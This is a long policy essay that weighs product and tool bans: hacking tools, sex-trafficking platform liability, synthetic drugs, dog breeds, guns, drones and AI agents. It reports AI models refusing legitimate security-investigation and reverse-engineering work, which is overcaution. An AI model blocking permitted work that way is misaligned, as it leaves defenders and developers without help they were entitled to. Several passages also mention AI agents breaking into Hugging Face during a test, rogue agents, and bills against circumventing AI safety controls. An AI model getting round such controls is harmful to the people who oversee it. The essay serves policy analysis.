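The Flipper Zero is a pocket device that reads and transmits several kinds of radio signal and costs about $170. Security testers use it to test door cards and remote controls. In February 2024, during a wave of car thefts, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said the government would ban devices used to copy the signals of wireless car keys, and he named the Flipper Zero.

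Security researchers replied that the Flipper Zero was the wrong target. Most modern car keys send a different code each time, so a recorded signal can't be reused later. Thieves more often use a relay attack, in which specialized equipment picks up the signal from a key inside a house and passes it to the car. A standard Flipper Zero can't do this, and its makers said they knew of no confirmed theft that involved one.

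Within weeks the government was talking about restricting such devices to legitimate users. In June 2024 Parliament instead made it an offense to possess or distribute electronic devices for the purpose of stealing cars. The proposed ban would have been misdirected, since the product contributed almost nothing to the thefts, and overbroad, since most of its owners were harmless. Critics quickly got the proposal changed, probably because anyone could check how the product worked.

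### Few prosecutions, but real fear

Computer-crime cases in Germany rarely end in conviction. Police recorded 13,206 cases of data spying, interception and related offenses, including preparation, in 2022. Courts convicted 43 people under section 202a and five under section 202b, which covers interception. The justice ministry's draft gives no figure for section 202c. Judging from press reports, the ministry put the number of proceedings that had ever involved security research below ten.

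The best-known of those cases concerned access to data rather than possession of a tool. A programmer found that a password in software from the company Modern Solution opened a database of other people's customer records. He reported the flaw, and a court later fined him. Petersen and colleagues place the conviction under section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* attributes it to section 202a, which fits the facts better.

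A law can do harm even when few people are prosecuted under it, because people who stay silent never reach a court. heise online describes credible reports of researchers who found flaws but did not disclose them for fear of prosecution. In Britain, four in five respondents to a 2020 survey by CyberUp, a campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act, said they worried about breaking the law while researching flaws or attackers. The campaign had an interest in that result, and the survey asked about the whole act, not just the tool offenses. Most of this evidence concerns accessing systems without permission, so repealing the tool offenses alone would probably leave much of the fear in place.

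### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and no stolen credentials left their systems. Fortune (2026) reported that a later account identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

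OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact. The description of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, although The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that its writer's team had a similar experience. The attacker did not face refusals because, as Willison (2026) notes, OpenAI had turned off its model's guardrails for the test. In this case the safeguards hindered only the victim, but a criminal using a public model would have faced them too. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

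David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, went further, arguing that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He cited a developer's unverified claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after American models refused to. As with the export directive of June 2026, his argument holds only for tasks that freely available models can do equally well.

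Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, much as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Small companies may not have approval when an attack comes, so Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. A ban on open weights after a rogue AI outbreak would remove that option. An earlier ban would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate rogue agents.

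Complaints about blocked work extend beyond security. In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported users' claims that Claude was refusing harmless reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from a finished copy). Some developers said Claude would not work on their own games. The reported restriction seems intended to stop people from cloning commercial games, so it is weak evidence about hacking safeguards. But analysts also reverse-engineer malware, and a crude filter could easily block them.

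### Warner's ban on bypassing AI controls

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would extend tool bans to AI. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) said the bill would prohibit software designed to "circumvent AI safety controls." A law that broad would cover many of the programs researchers publish to test whether a model can be jailbroken.

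The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) protects only controls that stop publicly released image and video models from generating child sexual abuse material. Each version of the offense also requires promoting or marketing the tool for getting around those controls. A tester who builds such a tool and keeps it private is probably safe from prosecution, but publishing it with an honest description of what it does may be an offense.

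The bill has no exemption for testers. It relies on civil suits, including suits by developers whose controls someone has subverted. An AI company could therefore seek $50,000 in statutory damages from a researcher who exposed its weak filter. A judge could reduce the award if the researcher had no reason to know the act was illegal, but a professional could rarely claim that.

The narrow scope makes these risks tolerable, since few people have an innocent use for such a tool. The danger is that Congress might enact the broader ban described in the press release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still used the broad description in November, when it listed the bill among proposals for the next Congress. A broader ban would need an exemption for testing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which uses similar language to ban tools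 for breaking copy protection, has such an exemption, but it requires permission from the computer's owner. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, the same requirement would let the developer decide who may look for the model's faults.

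## Did holding platforms liable for sex trafficking reduce it or move it?

A 2018 American law made websites liable for helping sex traffickers. Some sites closed whole sections within days, much as laws against hacking tools had frightened people whom prosecutors never charged. Most of the sex advertising reappeared elsewhere within about seven months, largely on foreign sites that American police found harder to investigate. Nobody has shown convincingly that trafficking went up or down.

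### What Congress changed

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website does not count as the publisher of what its users post. This blocks most lawsuits and state prosecutions over users' material, but it has never blocked federal criminal charges.

By 2015 Backpage was the dominant site for sex advertising. It had taken over much of the trade after Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Three girls whom traffickers had sold through Backpage sued the company. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) recounts their allegation that Backpage had built up its escort section to profit from traffickers. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2016 because of Section 230. The next year a Senate investigation found that Backpage had deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from ads before publishing them, which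 hid signs that the person for sale was a child.

The new law, usually called SESTA-FOSTA after the two bills behind it, passed the Senate on March 21, 2018, and President Trump signed it on April 11. It made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or up to 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the site contributes to trafficking. The law also made exceptions to Section 230. Fight for the Future (2025), a digital-rights group, says these exceptions expose platforms to federal and state laws, both civil and criminal. Victims could sue websites under federal trafficking law, and state prosecutors could bring charges that matched the federal offenses.

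Sex trafficking means commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or a person under 18. The basic offense does not require trafficking, so it also covers sites for adults who sell sex by choice. That is overbroad for a trafficking law, although prostitution is illegal in almost all of the country and some of the law's supporters also wanted to reduce it.

Prosecutors were able to shut down Backpage, the site that had done most to persuade Congress to act, without the new offense. The Justice Department seized the site on April 6, five days before the law was signed, and charged seven of the people behind it under older racketeering and money-laundering laws, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). Three former executives received prison sentences in 2024.

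### Why websites removed more than they had to

Craigslist closed its personals section on March 23, two days after the Senate vote, and told users that keeping it would put its other services at risk. Reddit closed several forums about sex work and also cited the law, the Daily Dot reported. Craigslist also stopped carrying ads for therapeutic massage, so Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon, lost his main way of finding clients.

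These were reasonable business decisions. Suppose a section earns $1 million a year and carries a 1% chance of a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so closing the section makes financial sense even if nearly every ad is harmless. Craigslist's personals were free to post, so even a tiny risk could outweigh what they earned. The harm to users hardly affects the calculation because the company does not bear it.

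The Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2025), which campaigns for sexual freedom, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that online censorship of sex workers had accelerated significantly since 2018. Woodhull had sued to overturn the law, so it is not a neutral source. There also seems to be no reliable count of how much lawful material websites took down, but Craigslist's decision alone removed a great many ordinary personal ads.

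### Where the advertising went

The best study of the closures, *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022), compared 153 American cities, some of which had relied on Backpage and Craigslist for sex advertising much more than others. If the closures had changed trafficking or violence, the cities that had used the two sites most should have seen the largest changes.

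By the seventh month, every 100 ads lost from the two sites had led to about 73 new ads on others, and more than three quarters of the increase was on offshore sites. Some sites also moved abroad, such as doublelist.com, which changed its registration from an American address to one in Paris.

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the four harms they studied. The table gives their best estimates and approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

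| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

Zeng and colleagues call these null results precise, which seems wrong for trafficking and homicide. Trafficking could have fallen or risen substantially without the data showing it. The number of reported cases also depends on how hard police and charities look for them, which is one reason to distrust claims such as the Daily Dot's that trafficking in San Francisco rose sharply after the law.

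The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the effect. About three quarters of the public's reports of suspected child trafficking to a national center concerned Backpage. If three quarters of the harm passed through the site (s = 0.75), the seizure stopped all of it there (c = 1), and 73% moved elsewhere (d = 0.73), harm would fall by about 20%. This is probably too optimistic, because the public may have reported Backpage so often because it was easy to find, and traffickers may have moved faster than other advertisers. Still, a fall of that size would fit within Zeng's range, so the lack of a measurable effect does not show that there was no effect.

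Some later evidence favors the law, but it is too uncertain to settle the question. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, studied prices on a site where customers review escorts. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose 7% to 17% relative to those for older people, which they interpret as a sign that traffickers were selling fewer minors. However, the paper is an unpublished draft, and the site does not list anyone as under 18, so they had to guess who might be. Higher prices could also mean that sellers were charging more for the added risk.

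### Did closing the sites make sex work more dangerous?

Critics predicted that sex workers would lose the means to screen clients and that some would return to the street. Much of their case rests on *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024). Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010, so the paper compares cities that had the section with cities that did not yet have it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the section reduced female homicides by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest that more sex workers met clients indoors and screened them first.

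The estimated 12% fall in homicides of women looks too large. Shah (2026), in *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, a review of the economic research, cites a homicide rate of 204 per 100,000 for street prostitutes. She thinks the country has roughly a million sex workers, of whom perhaps 10% to 15% work on the street. That implies 200 to 300 killings a year, or about 6% to 9% of the roughly 3,500 women murdered annually in the 2000s, so even preventing all of them would not produce a 12% fall. The number of sex workers could be twice as high, and some victims work indoors, so the calculation does not refute the study, but it does suggest that the real effect was smaller.

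The study also covers a different website in an earlier decade, and opening a site may not have the opposite effect of closing one, especially when substitutes already exist. *Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2022) extended the analysis to Backpage and again found an association with lower female homicide rates. Zeng's null result does not contradict either study, because its range for homicides includes the rise expected if the effect Cunningham and colleagues found had reversed.

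Surveys give more direct evidence of what sex workers experienced. Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, surveyed 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street for *Erased* (2020). Blunt and Wolf's short article on the same survey, also titled *Erased*, reports that the vast majority were worse off financially and less able to screen clients. A later survey of 440 sex workers by Melissa Ditmore and her team reached similar conclusions about losing online platforms, according to Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*. Neither survey could use a random sample, because there is no list of sex workers to draw from, and people hurt by the closures may have been more willing to answer. The reports of lost income and screening are credible because the tools did disappear, but they can't show how much violence increased.

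### What investigators lost

According to a 2019 FBI document that GAO describes, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators "was significantly decreased" after Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site, and it generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and formal requests through foreign governments can take months or years. Buyers and sellers also moved to social media and messaging apps, where encryption and disappearing messages made evidence harder to collect.

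The formula omits this drawback because it measures how much harmful activity remains, not how much of it police can stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose police interrupt 20 of every 100 trafficking cases, leaving 80. A closure then cuts the number of cases from 100 to 80, but police now interrupt only a tenth of them, leaving 72. The number of cases has fallen by 20%, but the harm has fallen by only 10%. If police could no longer interrupt any cases, 80 would remain and the closure would not have reduced the harm. The same problem could recur if hosting rules pushed AI agents onto foreign servers.

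Backpage was not a reliable partner, since it answered subpoenas while editing ads to hide evidence. It would be perverse to let a company profit from the sale of children because its records helped detectives. The FBI's experience supports preparing for a closure more than it supports tolerating the site. Prosecutors could have used their older powers against Backpage's owners while investigators arranged access to the sites its customers were likely to use next.

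Foreign sites are the main gap in the law. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022), an anti-trafficking report, argues that closing more of them would greatly disrupt traffickers, but concedes that sites operate overseas to avoid American law. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Crime Online*, propose letting judges order internet providers to block such sites. Blocking would reach offshore companies and has reduced piracy elsewhere, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether it would work against trafficking. It would also block harmless adult ads on the same sites and wouldn't affect messaging apps.

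### Lawsuits and the constitutional challenge

Supporters of the law had promised police new tools against websites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). By March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated offense, against the owner of CityXGuide, who later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. Gretta Goodwin, who directed the GAO report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to write off the law after three years. That was fair at the time, but the prosecutors' second reason would still apply once the law was no longer new.

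The better argument for the law is that it lets survivors sue. Prosecutors have limited time, and a conviction does not necessarily compensate anyone. GAO found only one suit under the new offense, and a court dismissed it, but GAO was not counting suits under the older trafficking statute that the Section 230 exception had made possible. Those have had mixed results. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case against Reddit, that victims must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking. A site that only ignored warnings could keep its immunity. In 2023 another appeals court let a victim sue Salesforce for selling business software to Backpage, but it found that Section 230 did not cover the claim, so the suit did not need the exception.

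Woodhull, Koszyk and others challenged the law in June 2018, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. A judge dismissed the case because he thought none of them faced a real threat of prosecution, but the federal appeals court in Washington revived it in 2020. In July 2023 that court upheld the law by reading it narrowly. It held that the new offense applies to people who intend to aid prostitution much as an accomplice would, but not to general advocacy or safety advice for sex workers.

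The ruling protected speakers in principle, but Craigslist had closed its personals more than five years earlier. Germany's constitutional court likewise narrowed the country's hacking-tool law only after researchers had withdrawn their programs. The American law required the GAO report but had no sunset clause, so Congress did not have to vote on the report's findings.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

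President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' material have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

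This is a better design than SESTA-FOSTA's. It targets the harmful images directly, whereas the 2018 law targeted prostitution to reduce trafficking. A platform can also comply by removing one image, so it has less reason to close a whole section. Displacement should matter less too. A sex ad that moves abroad may reach the same buyers, but an image that moves from a major social network to an obscure foreign site will usually reach fewer people the victim knows. If it moves to a private chat, though, the victim may never find it, and the removal system depends on victims finding and reporting images.

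Platforms still have an incentive to remove too much. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Checking consent takes time, and platforms have only 48 hours. Adult performers are especially exposed because a rival or former partner could falsely claim to represent them and request the removal of their legal work. The duties are too new for anyone to have measured how often this happens. Congress could keep the deadline and reduce the risk by letting the person who posted an image contest its removal afterwards and by penalizing knowingly false requests, as copyright law already does.

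## Do rules that name a product work worse than rules that name a danger?

When Backpage closed, many of its advertisers moved to other sites. The maker of a banned product can instead change the product until the ban no longer describes it. Rules that name a product work worse where such changes are easy, as they are with synthetic drugs. Broader rules have worked better for these drugs, although they cause arguments in court and still miss some substitutes. The answer is less clear for dogs and guns, partly because it is hard to measure how dangerous a dog or a gun accessory is before somebody gets hurt.

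### One carbon atom

American drug law relies mainly on lists of drugs called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A chemist can avoid a list by changing a part of the molecule that has little effect on what the drug does.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain, has a group of three carbon atoms at one end. Acetylfentanyl, which has two carbons there, is weaker than fentanyl but still a strong opioid. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did not add it to Schedule I until July 2015. The DEA added butyrylfentanyl, which has four carbons, in May 2016, and furanylfentanyl, which has a group containing a small ring instead, that November. Each time, officials had to identify the new drug, collect evidence of harm and publish an order, while the laboratory only had to change one ingredient in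 the last step of the recipe.

Suppose regulators take T months to ban a variant once it goes on sale, and makers then take m months to bring out the next one. The share of the time in which an unlisted version is on sale is:

T / (T + m)

If banning a product takes 12 months and developing a new variant takes one (both numbers are hypothetical), a legal variant is on sale for 12 of every 13 months, or 92% of the time. Makers who prepare the next variant before the ban arrives can raise this to 100%.

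### Broader drug laws

Congress tried to end this race in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. The law treats a substance intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug and it either has a similar or stronger effect or the seller presents it as having one. Sellers of stimulants called "bath salts" tried to avoid the law by printing "not for human consumption" on the packets.

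A bigger problem is that chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado heard experts disagree about a drug called AET and held that the law was too vague to apply to it. The DEA banned AET by name the next year. A verdict on one compound does not bind the next jury, so prosecutors may have to prove the same chemistry in each trial. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), they must also prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

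Britain has controlled over 500 new psychoactive substances under its older drug law, according to a forensic report by the Home Office (2018), but shops went on selling others openly as "legal highs." The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 went further and banned the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition does not depend on how dangerous a substance is, and it covers even tea, so Parliament had to add a list of exemptions for alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, medicines and food.

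Defendants soon disputed what the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covered. Some argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was exempt as a medicine, and two trials collapsed in 2017 before the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Others denied that nitrous oxide or synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, were psychoactive. The government won on all three points, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

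Police forces identified 332 shops that had stopped selling the drugs. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, and the Home Office's researchers think the Act may explain much of the fall because overall drug use did not also drop. They were assessing their own department's law, and they had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country. Still, it is hard to think of a better explanation for a fall that came just after the shops stopped selling.

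The Act did much less for the people most at risk. Street dealers became the main source of synthetic cannabinoids, and use in prisons continued or rose. The Conversation's *We predicted banning legal highs wouldn't work* reported that these drugs had become stronger and more expensive. The Home Office also found higher potency but said it was part of a worldwide trend. Deaths linked to the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. New substances kept appearing, possibly because the older law carried heavier penalties than the Act, so makers still had a reason to produce drugs that the older law didn't list.

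The United States defined fentanyl variants by their chemical structure, an approach between naming each drug and banning drugs by their effect. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned every "fentanyl-related substance," which it defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. The clause on replacing the molecule's three-carbon group with another of the same chemical type would alone have covered acetylfentanyl, butyrylfentanyl and furanylfentanyl. Congress extended the order several times (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*) and made the ban permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The attorney general may publish a list of these substances, but anything that meets the chemical definition is covered whether or not it is listed (*HALT Fentanyl Act explained*, 2025).

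Prosecutors therefore have to prove only a drug's structure, not its effect. That avoids the worst arguments under the Analogue Act, but it is less accurate because structure is only a rough guide to what a drug does. Some of the banned substances are weaker than fentanyl, as Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* points out, and one of them might prove useful. The 2025 Act partly allows for this by making research on any Schedule I drug easier, according to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act Unpacking Its Significant Reforms for Controlled Substance Research* (2025).

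The Government Accountability Office found that crime laboratories' reports of fentanyl-related substances fell by roughly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. This is good evidence that the class definition stopped most of the small chemical changes. The definition did little about ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell on the street and caused far more deaths.

The definition also does not cover nitazenes, which have a different chemical core. A Swiss company developed these opioids in the 1950s but never sold them as medicines, and some are much stronger than fentanyl. One of them, isotonitazene, began turning up in the drug supply in 2019, a year after the DEA's order and around the time that China, the main source of the chemicals, banned fentanyl relatives as a class. The timing suggests that the bans led suppliers to switch to nitazenes, but that can't be the whole explanation,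 because nitazenes also spread in European countries where fentanyl had never been common. The DEA at first added nitazenes to the schedules one at a time, while Britain adopted a class definition for them in January 2025.

### Pit bulls and XL bullies

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned four types of dog, of which the pit bull terrier was the most common. BVA and BSAVA (2023), two British veterinary associations, cite a review that found no significant fall in dog bites five years later. Dogs killed 11 people in the decade to 1990, 17 in the next decade and 32 in the one after that, according to an LSE blog post. But James McNally, a witness before a House of Commons committee, agreed that bites and deaths caused by the banned types had gone down. If he is right, the Act worked on the dogs it named, but deaths caused by other dogs rose by more than enough to offset this. His claim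 is difficult to check because death certificates rarely record the breed, according to the ONS (2023), the national statistics office.

After a series of deaths, the XL bully, a large and muscular relative of the pit bull, became the fifth banned type of dog. Since February 1, 2024, owners in England and Wales have needed a certificate to keep one, and they must neuter the dog and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. In *A year on since the XL Bully ban* (2025), Christine Middlemiss, the government's chief veterinary officer, defended the decision as urgent because XL bullies had been involved in so many fatal attacks.

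Officials identify XL bullies by their looks. A dog qualifies if it meets a minimum height and has enough of the listed characteristics, about two thirds of them according to an animal behaviorist in Countryfile's *Two years on*. Assessors told the BBC for *100 dogs a month destroyed since XL bully ban* that as many as a third of the registered dogs may not be XL bullies.

Bites have continued to rise. Police in England and Wales recorded 30,276 offences in 2023 in which an out-of-control dog injured a person or a guide dog, then 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025, according to BBC's *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'*. Other BBC counts differ somewhat but also show an increase.

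Deaths are harder to interpret. V2 Radio's *Deaths from dog bites surge more than 200% in a year* (2026) gives a safety charity's figures, which rose from six deaths in 2022 to 20 in 2023, before the ban took effect. Official figures fell from 15 in 2023 to eight by mid-November 2024, but Vet Times (2024) reported a speaker's objection that these went by the dates of inquests and death certificates, and that counting by the date of the attack showed little difference. Numbers this small also vary a lot by chance. If the true average were eight deaths a year, almost any total between three and 14 would be unsurprising. One better year therefore proves little, although 20 deaths seems too many to be chance alone.

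Poling's *'I dread the phone ringing'* counts at least six people killed in attacks involving XL bullies in the 12 months after the ban. Critics see the deaths as proof that the ban has failed, but they also help explain why the government chose this dog. According to a BBC report, owners have registered about 57,000 XL bullies, out of roughly 13 million dogs in the country. Six deaths would be one for every 9,500 registered XL bullies. If all other dogs killed ten people in the same year, which is probably an overestimate, that would be one for every 1.3 million. Many XL bullies are unregistered, but even if the true number were five times the registered one, each would still be more than 25 times as likely to kill someone as another dog.

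So the name "XL bully" did track the danger of death fairly well. The ban was still overbroad, since almost no XL bullies kill anyone, and it was never likely to reduce the total number of bites, most of which probably come from other dogs. A surgeon, Vivien Lees, told the BBC that some of the worst injuries had become less common since the ban. Removing very strong dogs could be expected to have that effect, though this is one doctor's impression. Two years is also a short trial, because the law lets existing dogs live out their lives. The police lead on dangerous dogs told Poling that attacks would probably get worse before they got better, as dogs bought before the ban reached maturity.

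These figures can't separate the effect of the breed from the effect of the owner. People who want a frightening dog may choose an XL bully and then treat it badly, and they could do the same with another breed. STV News' *Has ban on XL Bully dogs made Scots safer* reports fears that the Cane Corso will be next. Breeders can also change the dog. In Vet Times' *Call to action following increase in dog attacks*, the researcher John Tulloch warned that a type's build can shift within a few generations.

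### Rules on owners

In *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026), Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, argues that the law should focus on irresponsible ownership, training and socialization. The behaviorist interviewed by Countryfile recommends Spain's approach, in which people who want a powerful dog must show that they can handle it. British law already has one rule about behavior, which makes it an offense to let any dog get dangerously out of control. That rule applies only once someone has been hurt or has good reason to fear being hurt.

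Owner licensing would act earlier, but Britain scrapped its old dog license in 1987 because few people complied and it cost too much to run. Irresponsible owners would be the least likely to apply for a new one. The present ban is also expensive to enforce. The government expected about 10,000 XL bullies. The police's annual kennel costs for seized dogs rose from £4 million in 2018 to £25 million in the ban's first year. License fees might at least pay for inspectors, as the charities that support licensing intend.

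The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025) found an "evidence void" behind the breed rules. The committee, which checks how government policy affects animals, supports investigating serious bites somewhat as a coroner investigates a death, recording the dog's breed, its training and what provoked it. These investigations should probably come before any choice between breed bans and licenses, because nobody now has the data to compare them.

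The government has begun to mix the two approaches. From November 1, 2026, owners of banned types must not leave a child under 12 near the dog at home without an adult, according to Defra's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026). The rule regulates behavior, and the minister who announced it said young children should be supervised around every breed. Defra also dropped the requirement to insure these dogs because the only company offering the insurance had withdrawn.

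### Bayonet mounts and bump stocks

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of new "assault weapons" for ten years. The law named a number of models, such as the Colt AR-15. It also covered any semi-automatic rifle (one that fires a single shot per trigger pull) that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a grenade launcher, and a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one.

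Manufacturers could therefore keep the pistol grip and remove the rest. Colt sold a version of the AR-15 that had no bayonet mount or flash suppressor but fired the same ammunition just as fast. Some of the features may make a gun easier to hide or control, but none is essential to the harm it can do.

The same law banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. This was closer to a capability-based rule, because magazine size determines how long someone can shoot without reloading, and the limit is easy to check. Congress weakened it by exempting the millions of large magazines already in circulation. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the law for the Justice Department in 2004, found that assault weapons were used in only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban. The ban on the weapons themselves could not have affected more than that share, even with perfect enforcement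 and no switching to other guns. Congress let the law expire in September 2004.

The dispute over bump stocks shows that a legal definition can fail to cover the danger it was written for even when it names no product. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger." A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's finger and the rifle can fire hundreds of rounds a minute. In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had previously told makers that such devices were legal, but it reclassified them as machine guns in 2018.

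In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the federal rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the trigger resets before every shot, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent focused on the shooter, who pulls the trigger once and then only has to keep pushing the rifle forward. Thomas's reading fits the mechanism better, while Sotomayor's better fits the law's purpose. Congress's 1934 definition described how machine guns worked at the time, and inventors later found another way to fire nearly as fast.

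A limit on the rate of fire would address the danger more directly. But it would need a standard test, because the rate depends partly on the shooter, and some people can fire an ordinary rifle at a similar rate without any device.

### When a name is good enough

With a named ban, people know exactly what they may not sell, which matters most when the penalty is prison, and officials can start enforcing it as soon as it takes effect. A laboratory can match a seized powder to a reference sample, so a jury doesn't have to decide what "similar" means. The British government went back to naming substances after passing its general ban, the 2016 Act. It brought another group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older law in December 2016. It added nitrous oxide in 2023, after the Home Office had found no sign that the 2016 Act reduced its use.

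A rule that names a product works well enough when variants are slow or expensive to make. If a new type of dog takes five years to become popular and the government bans it within a year after that, a legal substitute is available at most a sixth of the time. The advantage disappears if the government takes ten years to act. When variants are cheap to make, as with fentanyl, the rule has to cover a whole class.

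The case for a capability-based rule also depends on whether anyone can measure the danger before harm occurs. A gun's magazine size is easy to measure. Whether a substance is psychoactive is harder to prove and has little bearing on how harmful it is. For dogs, *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* (2026) proposes assessing each animal's risk of biting, which would be fairer than judging its head shape but impractical for 13 million dogs. Where nobody can measure the danger well, regulators usually choose a rough substitute, such as a chemical structure or, for AI models, the amount of computing power used in training.

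Open-source AI agents resemble synthetic drugs much more than dogs, because anyone can copy the code, rename it and publish it within a day. If officials took 30 days to ban each new version, one that wasn't yet banned would be available about 97% of the time. A ban on agents that can copy themselves to other machines would also cover the renamed versions, if testers could reliably detect that ability.

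## What did the rules for hobby drones achieve, and do they fit hobbyist AI agents?

American rules for hobby drones gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a list of owners and put a radio identifier in many new models. They also made the government more willing to allow new kinds of flight. There is little sign that they reduced dangerous flying, partly because local police could not look up an owner while the drone was in the air. A register of hobbyist AI agents would be harder to use, since one agent can run as hundreds of copies and its owner may be in another country. It could still be useful on websites that turn away unregistered agents.

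### Registration before Christmas

Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in 2015 by early August. A drone crashed on the White House lawn that January, and in July others kept firefighting aircraft away from a California wildfire. According to National Law Review, officials worried that holiday sales would put "hundreds of thousands" more in the air.

The reports were poor evidence of danger. A pilot who glimpses a small object at high speed can easily mistake a bird or balloon for a drone, and usually nobody recovers the object. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, examined 1,270 reports and found that most described no serious safety risk, according to General Aviation News (2017). The academy wanted that result, but GAO, an independent auditor, also had doubts. Its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) reported that the FAA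 had received over 6,000 sightings since 2014 and could not verify that most of them involved drones. According to General Aviation News (2018), a safety team from government and industry warned regulators against basing decisions on the data.

The government announced in October 2015 that it would require drone registration, and the FAA published the rule on December 16, without the usual public comment period. Owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with a number. The maximum penalty for not registering was three years in prison.

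The lower weight limit came from a task force that estimated how often a falling drone would kill someone on the ground:

deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × people per square meter × area of a person × share of people outdoors × chance that a hit is fatal

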